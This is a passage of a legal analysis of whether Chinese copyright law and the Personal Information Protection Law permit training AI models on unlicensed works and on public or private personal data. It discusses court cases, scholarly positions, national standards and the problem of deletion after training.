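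A more direct test is before the Beijing Internet Court. Ma Qiang (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, reports that four illustrators sued the developers of Trik, an image generator, in 2024 for training on their works without consent. The case was pending when Ma wrote and still appears to be undecided. Cai and Qiu wrote on 26 November 2026 that it was impossible to tell from existing cases how a court would treat a developer's own pre-training on lawfully obtained works. Any appeal in the illustrators' case would go to the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. Ye and colleagues quote that court's vice-president, Du Changhui, as saying in 2025 that the law should favour access to data during pre-training and give more weight to owners' rights when a model generates and spreads content.

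The Supreme People's Court has not settled the question of unlicensed training. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (Liu Yan, 2026) reports that Li Jian, who heads the Court's intellectual property division, said the September Opinion made no rule on it because views differed so widely. The Court's separate copyright interpretation, which took effect on 1 September, is unlikely to contain an answer, since the Court still described the question as open six days later.

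The Opinion does change the rules on evidence. An owner who sues over generated content must first show that the AI produced it and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence of where the training data came from and how the training worked. This helps the owner of a character that a model copies closely, but an author whose novel merely improved a model's prose has no similar output to show, and so cannot make the developer produce that evidence.

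### Whether training copies infringe

Wei Yuanshan (2025), in *生成式人工智能训练数据的著作权法因应*, argues that AI training does not need a fair-use rule. Wei would create one only if unlicensed training infringed copyright, a permission requirement held back the technology, and no simpler form of licensing would work. In Wei's view, unlicensed training does not infringe, because collecting works and training on them are non-work use.

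Wei applies copyright to the output instead. Before release, developers generate content mainly to test the model, which Wei treats as fair use. After release, Wei considers output infringing unless it changes a work so much that it goes beyond adaptation. Wei sees no need for an exception there either, reasoning that liability at that point would not hold back the technology. Li An, by contrast, would apply copyright to text and image generators because they learn expression. The Shanghai appeal ruling is closer to Wei's view, and under both, the developer's legal position is weakest on the stored dataset.

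Ye and colleagues propose distinguishing copies by how long they last. China has declined to treat temporary copies as reproduction, both in treaty negotiations and in its own regulations. A developer who clears each work from memory after analysing it would therefore not infringe, but one who stores crawled works would need an exception. A Shanghai court made this distinction in a criminal case against Yicha, a website that converted web pages for its users. The operator called its copies temporary but kept them on its server after sending them to users, and the court treated this as infringement. A developer who keeps a dataset for the next model makes equally durable copies but, unlike Yicha, does not show them to readers.

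### Whether owners could license their works

Wang Nai and Gu Xinyu reported in August 2026 that the Chinese industry had disclosed no large paid licensing deals for training material. Twenty-two institutions from publishing, media, technology and other fields had started building a shared corpus on the principle of permission before use. Some rights holders, including the web-fiction company COL, had built their own models.

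The lack of deals supports the developers' claim that licensing cannot work at this scale. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, cite the cost of contacting owners, the difficulty of verifying ownership and the complexity of licensing terms. Even Lu, who wants permission to come first, concedes that clearing rights one work at a time is almost impossible.

But the same newspaper report suggests another explanation. Most AI companies had never offered to buy rights and had concealed the sources of their data before launching their products. A publishing employee said that many publishers were not yet aware of the issue and showed little interest. A market is unlikely to form while AI companies can use works without paying and many publishers do not know that they have rights to sell. The shared corpus shows that large institutions can pool their rights, but it is weak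 evidence that thousands of individual illustrators could do the same.

Research firm IDC valued China's market for basic AI data services at 6.26 billion yuan in 2025. That figure does not measure licensing income, which the report's media analyst says is not yet significant. If licensing deals are signed, rights holders may struggle to check what they are owed. Li Yanbing of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics notes that under pay-per-use contracts the platform normally holds the usage data and so controls the price in practice.

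Two national standards from 2025 offer a partial substitute for licensing. Under them, providers should not collect data that others have clearly put off limits, for instance through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Ye and colleagues read the standards as generally demanding permission. For crawled pages, the standards look more like an opt-out, since the provider must keep records and respect refusals but need not ask first. The standards are also voluntary. Lu reports that one publisher has begun printing a ban on AI training on its copyright pages, but a crawler may collect the text from another source that lacks the notice.

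### Harm to the market and unlawful sources

All three court cases concerned pictures that looked like the originals. Many authors have a different fear, that AI will flood the market with new works that copy nobody in particular. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin cite the American case *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which the judge took this "market dilution" seriously but found that the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of it. In China, a copyright owner could argue that dilution is unreasonable harm under Article 24. To prove this, the owner would have to separate AI's effect on sales from other influences, and then link that effect to the training.

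Cai and Qiu treat training on unlawfully obtained works as infringement without reaching the fair-use question. Fu Gang, a lawyer whom Wang Nai and Gu Xinyu interviewed, separates how the works were obtained from whether training on them is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* an American judge found training on books to be fair use but rejected the defence for pirated copies, and Anthropic later settled for 1.5 billion dollars. Under this approach a developer can owe damages for the download even if the training itself was lawful. The difference matters most for the finished model, because a copyright owner who can challenge only the download has a weaker case for making the developer withdraw the model. The National Data Administration's November draft would let a developer keep the model after meeting its liability.

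### Three models compared

Suppose a company crawls a million web novels from public pages, stores them and trains a general chatbot. A second company tunes an image model on 200 pictures by one illustrator so that customers can order new pictures in the same style. A university team copies several thousand novels to study how the language has changed, and publishes only its findings. None of the three has permission. The table applies each position to these three examples. Several entries extend a position beyond what its holders have decided.

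| Position | Web-novel chatbot | Illustrator's style | University study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of Article 24 (Cai and Qiu) | Infringes | Infringes | Probably infringes, because of the number of copies |
| Non-work use (Wei) | Training lawful | Training lawful | Lawful |
| Graded rules (Li An) | Fair use unless authors opt out | Infringes without a licence | Fair use |
| Case-by-case factors (Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin) | Probably fair use with safeguards | Probably infringes | Probably fair use |
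| Statutory licence | Lawful on payment | Depends on the licence's scope | Probably free, under fair use |
| Hangzhou court's reasoning | Fair use unless the owner proves harm or misuse | Uncertain | Probably fair use |
| Shanghai appeal court's reasoning | Infringes if output closely matches a novel | Infringes if output closely matches a picture | Probably lawful |

Hu's view would presumably count against both companies, though "most" leaves room for the university.

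The positions differ most on the illustrator's case. Li An would protect the illustrator, as would Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin, because the company singled out one person's work to compete with it. The illustrator would lose under the Shanghai reasoning if the new pictures take only the style. The Hangzhou court ordered the deletion of a LoRA that contained a character's original design, so the illustrator would have to show that the tuned model also captured something more specific than style.

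The university does worst under the strict reading, even though it sells nothing, because the research exception allows only a small number of copies. If the team gave its dataset to a chatbot company, a Chinese court would have to decide whether the research purpose still covered the copies, and the company would need its own defence. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin describe a 2024 ruling in which a Hamburg court excused a non-profit group that had built a free image dataset for research, although companies could use it too.

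## Whether personal information may be used for training

Under the PIPL, a company needs a legal basis for using information about identifiable people in training, even if copyright law fully exempts the training. Chinese court judgments, for example, have no copyright, but they may name the parties and describe their debts, illnesses or divorces. A photographer can license a portrait for training but cannot consent on behalf of the person in it.

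### Legal bases in the PIPL

The PIPL applies to recorded information about an identified or identifiable person, and it treats collection and storage as forms of handling. A developer therefore needs a legal basis as soon as its crawler saves a page containing such information. In copyright, a developer can argue that a machine which only extracts patterns does not use the work, but that argument would not help under the PIPL, at least for the stored dataset.

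Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) permits the handling of personal information in seven situations: with the person's consent; when necessary for a contract with the person or for managing staff; when necessary for statutory duties; in emergencies; for news reporting and similar work in the public interest; when the handling is reasonable and the information has been publicly disclosed; and in other situations provided by laws or administrative regulations.

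The developer of a commercial chatbot can seldom rely on any of these legal bases other than consent and public disclosure. Its contract with a user may cover handling a question in order to answer it, but answering the question does not require training the next model on it. Training is not news reporting either. The State Council could add another basis by regulation, as it could add a copyright exception.

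European Union law also lets developers rely on their "legitimate interests" unless the person's own interests or rights override them. Pernice's *AI model training* examines whether developers should choose that basis or consent. The Chinese list has no such general basis, so a developer cannot justify training simply by showing that the model's benefits outweigh the intrusion.

Consent must be voluntary, explicit and informed, and a company must ask again if its purpose changes. A shop that collected customers' messages to handle complaints would need new consent to train a model on them. Under Article 23, a company that passes personal information to another company must name the recipient and obtain separate consent, meaning consent to that specific act. The National Data Administration's November draft would let data buyers train models on the data by default, but it also bars AI companies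 from infringing other people's privacy, according to Sina (2026).

Article 27 allows a company to handle publicly disclosed personal information without consent "within a reasonable scope" (Creemers and Webster, 2021, *Translation*), unless the person clearly refuses. The company does need consent if the handling has a major effect on the person's rights and interests. The law does not define "reasonable scope" or "major effect".

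Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, which includes biometric, health, financial and location data, religious beliefs, and anything about children under 14. A company needs a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict safeguards to use it, and Article 29 requires separate consent. Article 13 waives consent for publicly disclosed information, and a developer might rely on this to use a public post about an illness. But Article 27 requires consent when the use has a major effect on the person, and a court could readily find such an effect because the law classes information as sensitive when its misuse can easily harm the person.

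The PIPL does not apply to anonymised information. Under Article 73, information is anonymised only if nobody can identify the person from it and nobody can reverse the process. Information that identifies someone only in combination with other data is "de-identified", and the law still applies to it. Removing names from a social media post does not anonymise it if the post still mentions the writer's village, job and rare disease. Developers can remove phone numbers and identity card numbers automatically, but reliably anonymising billions of pages of ordinary prose is far harder.

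### The dispute over "reasonable scope"

Whether a company may train on personal information from the public web without consent depends mainly on Article 27. Liu Xiaochun's *已公开个人信息保护和利用的规则建构* (2022) discusses the article in general terms. Liu argues that Chinese law, unlike EU and American law, treats disclosed information as a separate category and reduces the person's control to a right to opt out. In Liu's view, whether a use is reasonable should depend on how the information became public, how sensitive it is and what the company does with it. Liu also proposes exceptions to the right to opt out, to protect the public interest in the information.

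Wang Wanqing (2026), a master's student at East China University of Political Science and Law, applies the article to training in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*. Wang treats information that people published themselves separately from information that the law required someone to publish.

Wang Wanqing argues that people who post about themselves make the information easy to collect and hard to control. A reasonable person foresees this and accepts the risks, so a company need not ask for consent again. Wang takes this reasoning from a 2022 article on disclosed information in general by Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University. Wang also argues that training adds little risk, because the developer wants statistical patterns and has no interest in any one person. On this view, the main danger is a leak, and leaking information that is already public does not necessarily hurt anyone. Developers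 also usually mask, cut up and standardise the data first, which makes it harder to connect to a person.

Personal information that had to be disclosed, such as details in a court judgment, needs a different argument because the people concerned did not choose to publish it. The usual test is whether the new use fits the purpose of the disclosure. Wang Wanqing admits that training may depart from that purpose but favours a loose reading to promote the industry. Wang argues that a general model can serve many public goals and so indirectly serves the original purpose.

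Zhang Xinbao (2024), a law professor at Renmin University of China, reaches a similar conclusion in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*. Zhang would interpret the "purpose of disclosure" loosely enough to let developers use publicly disclosed information.

Huang Pei (2024), of Tongji University, doubts that present law allows personal information to be used for training. *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制* tests training against two theories of "reasonable scope". Under the first, the new use must fit the purpose of the disclosure, and under the second, it must fit the setting in which people shared the information. Huang concludes that the technology makes both tests hard to meet. A general model has no fixed purpose to compare with the original one, and someone who answered a question on a gardening forum in 2012 could hardly have expected the answer to train a chatbot.

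*论相对公开个人信息的合理使用* (2024), an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, argues that information is not always either public or private, because much of what people post is only "relatively" public, intended for a particular audience or setting. The article would allow reuse only if it matches the person's expectations of privacy. It would also check whether the disclosure was lawful, whether the company had to notify the person, and whether the company kept its handling of the information within limits.

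The argument from accepted risk is weakest for old posts, whose writers could not have foreseen generative AI. It also understates the harm, since Wang Wanqing concedes elsewhere in the article that a model may reconnect scattered facts to a particular person and that collecting many such facts can produce a profile of them. The argument for compulsory disclosure has a more basic flaw, because the purpose test excludes almost no general-purpose model if serving public goals in general is enough to pass it.

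Even so, the broad reading of Article 27 has a firmer basis in the text than the equivalent argument in copyright. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists permitted uses, none of which fits commercial training, whereas Article 27 of the PIPL sets an open standard and does not mention the purpose of disclosure. A judge could find it reasonable to train on ordinary public posts if the developer filters out identifying details and prevents the model from repeating them. The same argument would be much harder to make for faces, voices or medical histories. Wang Wanqing does not make it, and would require separate consent for sensitive information that training needs, even if the information is public.

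The right to refuse creates another difficulty for the broad reading. People can refuse only if they know that a company has their information, and crawlers do not notify them. Wang Wanqing proposes that developers publish a general account of the public personal data they use, notify users when data may relate to them, offer a simple way to object, and keep detailed source records for regulators. People could learn from a general account that a company used forum posts, but not whether it used theirs.

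### Consent or a new exemption

Consent remains the main basis for training on undisclosed information, such as private messages. Zhang Xinbao would keep it, but relax the limits on purpose and adjust the rules on notice and consent. A user might then agree to the training of AI models in general, without knowing what each model will do. The company would not have to ask again for every new product, but such broad consent gives the user little real control.

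Few scholars writing on generative AI defend the consent rule as it stands. Huang Pei, who reads the current law strictly, would change how informed consent works and rewrite the rules on disclosed information. One reason is that developers cannot fully explain what happens inside a large language model, so they cannot properly inform the people whose consent they seek.

Wan Meixiu (2024), in *生成式人工智能对个人信息保护的挑战与治理路径*, proposes replacing informed consent with "weak consent". Data use would be limited by risk instead of purpose, so developers would have to keep the risk to people low but would not have to specify every use in advance. Wan argues that protection based purely on individual rights obstructs the industry, but would keep those rights alongside risk controls. In *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, Lin Tao (2025) calls for a similar shift, with lenient rules for the data that goes into a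 model and strict rules for what comes out.

Strict control of output suits personal information fairly well, because much of the harm occurs when a model reveals something about a person. But a dataset can leak or be stolen before the model is even used, and the output of open models is as hard to control for personal information as it is for copyright.

Other proposals focus on the data. Ma Enlin (2024), in *生成式人工智能应用中个人信息保护面临的挑战与应对*, proposes de-identifying training data, supervising riskier applications more strictly, and creating a framework for the reasonable use of public information. *生成式人工智能个人信息利用的规范体系*, an article in a Beihang University journal, proposes replacing the absolute standard of anonymisation with a relative one. Under a relative standard, data generally counts as anonymous if the company holding it could not realistically identify anyone from it, even if others could.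 That would take far more training data outside the PIPL, but the data could become identifiable again if it reached a company with better records to match it against.

Ye Xiongbiao (2025) agrees that the existing rules do not suit generative AI, but puts more weight on their failure to protect people. In *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护*, Ye calls for the state to control risk by imposing obligations on the designers, developers and providers of AI systems. This addresses a weakness of individual consent, since one person's refusal does little to change how a company builds its dataset.

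A court could read Article 27 generously, but a new legal basis would need a law or an administrative regulation. Article 62 requires the Cyberspace Administration to coordinate special rules on personal information for AI, but the agency's own departmental rules could not add a basis to Article 13.

Zhang Xinbao also proposes a defence for developers facing lawsuits. Under Article 69, a company that harms someone by mishandling personal information must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault. Zhang Xinbao would let developers prove this by showing that they met the regulators' requirements. This would give developers a strong reason to comply, but people's protection would depend on how strict those requirements were.

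### National standards and enforcement

Two voluntary national standards, both in force since 1 November 2025, contain the most detailed requirements. The standard on service safety supports the official filing of services that can influence public opinion, so developers have a practical reason to follow it.

The standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data requires consent for personal information, or another situation provided by laws and administrative regulations. For sensitive information, it requires separate consent, with the same alternative. Under this wording, a developer can rely on Article 27 for public posts. The standard's assessment procedure is stricter because assessors must look for records of each person's authorisation, with no alternative, and a dataset passes only if it meets every expected result for collection. A developer with a sound legal basis could therefore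 still fail the assessment. For fine-tuning, the requirement itself is stricter, and the developer must have the person's authorisation for any personal information left after filtering.

The service safety standard, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), requires consent "and" compliance with other circumstances set by law. Taken literally, this would require consent even for public information. The companion standard has "or" in Chinese, which matches the PIPL, so the "and" may be a translation error. The service safety standard also forbids providers to collect personal information from anyone who has refused to authorise it. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

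The pre-training standard only recommends de-identification. It advises providers to separately store the details that could re-identify people and to restrict access to those details. It also requires providers to tag each sample that came from a user with an identifier for that user. The identifier helps a provider find and delete a person's data, but it also keeps the dataset subject to the PIPL.

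The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 7 August 2026 that would add duties for anyone handling the personal information of more than 10 million people. Zhang Ying (2026), in *“否决权”被撤回*, a commentary first published by Internet Law Review, explains that a November 2025 version covered large platforms, defined by their number of users. The new threshold is based on how many people's information a company handles, so it would cover AI developers that run no platform. The officer responsible for personal information would join the company's management and could report directly to the regulator, and the company would face compliance audits. Caixin Global (2026) lists encryption, de-identification, access controls and anonymisation among the draft's measures. These measures protect data a company already holds and would not give it a new basis for training.

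Recent enforcement has focused on other problems. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stronger AI enforcement to the labelling of AI-generated content and to rules for particular sectors. HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) describes cases that the Cyberspace Administration published on 15 September. In one, a property company in Chongqing collected more than 5,000 customers' facial records for marketing without separate consent, and the local regulator warned and fined it. The case did not involve training, but a developer collecting faces for a dataset would also need separate consent.

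### Chat records

Both standards require a record of the user's authorisation before a provider trains on what the user typed. Under Article 16 of the PIPL, a company also may not refuse service to someone who withholds consent, unless it needs the information to provide the service. A chatbot can answer a question without keeping it for training, so a provider that makes consent to training a condition of use would probably breach Article 16.

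A user's authorisation does not cover other people whose information they share, such as a colleague whose medical report they paste in or relatives in a family group chat. Wang Wanqing describes a case involving a similar problem, in which Tencent, which runs WeChat, sued a company that had collected and used WeChat data about its own users and the people they chatted with. The court found unfair competition, partly because the company had endangered the security of those users' information. It recognised Tencent's interest in the data it lawfully held, based on Tencent's investment and its duty to protect users. The case did not concern AI training, and the ruling protected Tencent's competitive position more directly than the people in the chats.

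### Scraped social media posts

A developer that scrapes posts must consider the platform's interests as well as those of the people who wrote them. Wang Wanqing recommends buying access through the platform's official interface where the platform has a competitive interest in the data. Article 18 of the Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, requires companies that crawl data to assess the effect on the service they crawl. A licence from the platform reduces the risk of an unfair-competition claim, but the developer must still satisfy Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law for each writer.

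A dispute in July 2025 shows how public facts can become more intrusive when combined. A user complained that WeChat's AI search, given a name, had returned a kind of personal CV and articles mentioning the name. Tencent replied that the feature used only public information. The complaint was about search, which can produce such a profile without a model being trained on the person's data. But a model trained on the same pages might make similar connections, which the writer of any one post would have little reason to expect.

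### Deletion after training

Article 47 requires a company to delete personal information when the person withdraws consent or the company has handled the information unlawfully, among other cases. If someone refuses under Article 27 and the company keeps handling their information, the handling becomes unlawful and the company must delete the information. The pre-training standard requires providers to delete a person's information on request within a set time. It does not mention models already trained on that information.

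The company can remove a post from its dataset and leave it out of the next training run. Removing the post's influence from a finished model is much harder, because training spreads that influence across the parameters. Where deletion is technically difficult, Article 47 requires the company to stop all handling of the information except storage and security measures. If the parameters count as the person's information, a single person's request would require the company to stop running the model.

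A court would probably try to avoid that result. Article 15 helps somewhat, because withdrawing consent does not invalidate earlier handling of the information. A company could argue that lawful training ended before the withdrawal and that the model contains only statistical patterns. This argument is plausible if a post left no recognisable trace in the model, but it fails if the model still gives the person's address when someone asks, because the company is then disclosing the information again.

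Zhang Xinbao accepts that technical constraints limit people's rights over training data. The Beihang article proposes a right to "reasonable" erasure, which could mean deleting the source data, blocking answers about the person and omitting the data from later models. Wang Wanqing would hold a provider liable if it received a request and failed to take necessary measures that it could have taken. These solutions would keep the model running, but blocking answers hides information without removing it, and other users may find a way round the block. Under Article 50, a person can sue if the provider rejects their request, and the court would then have to decide whether a model's parameters contain personal information.
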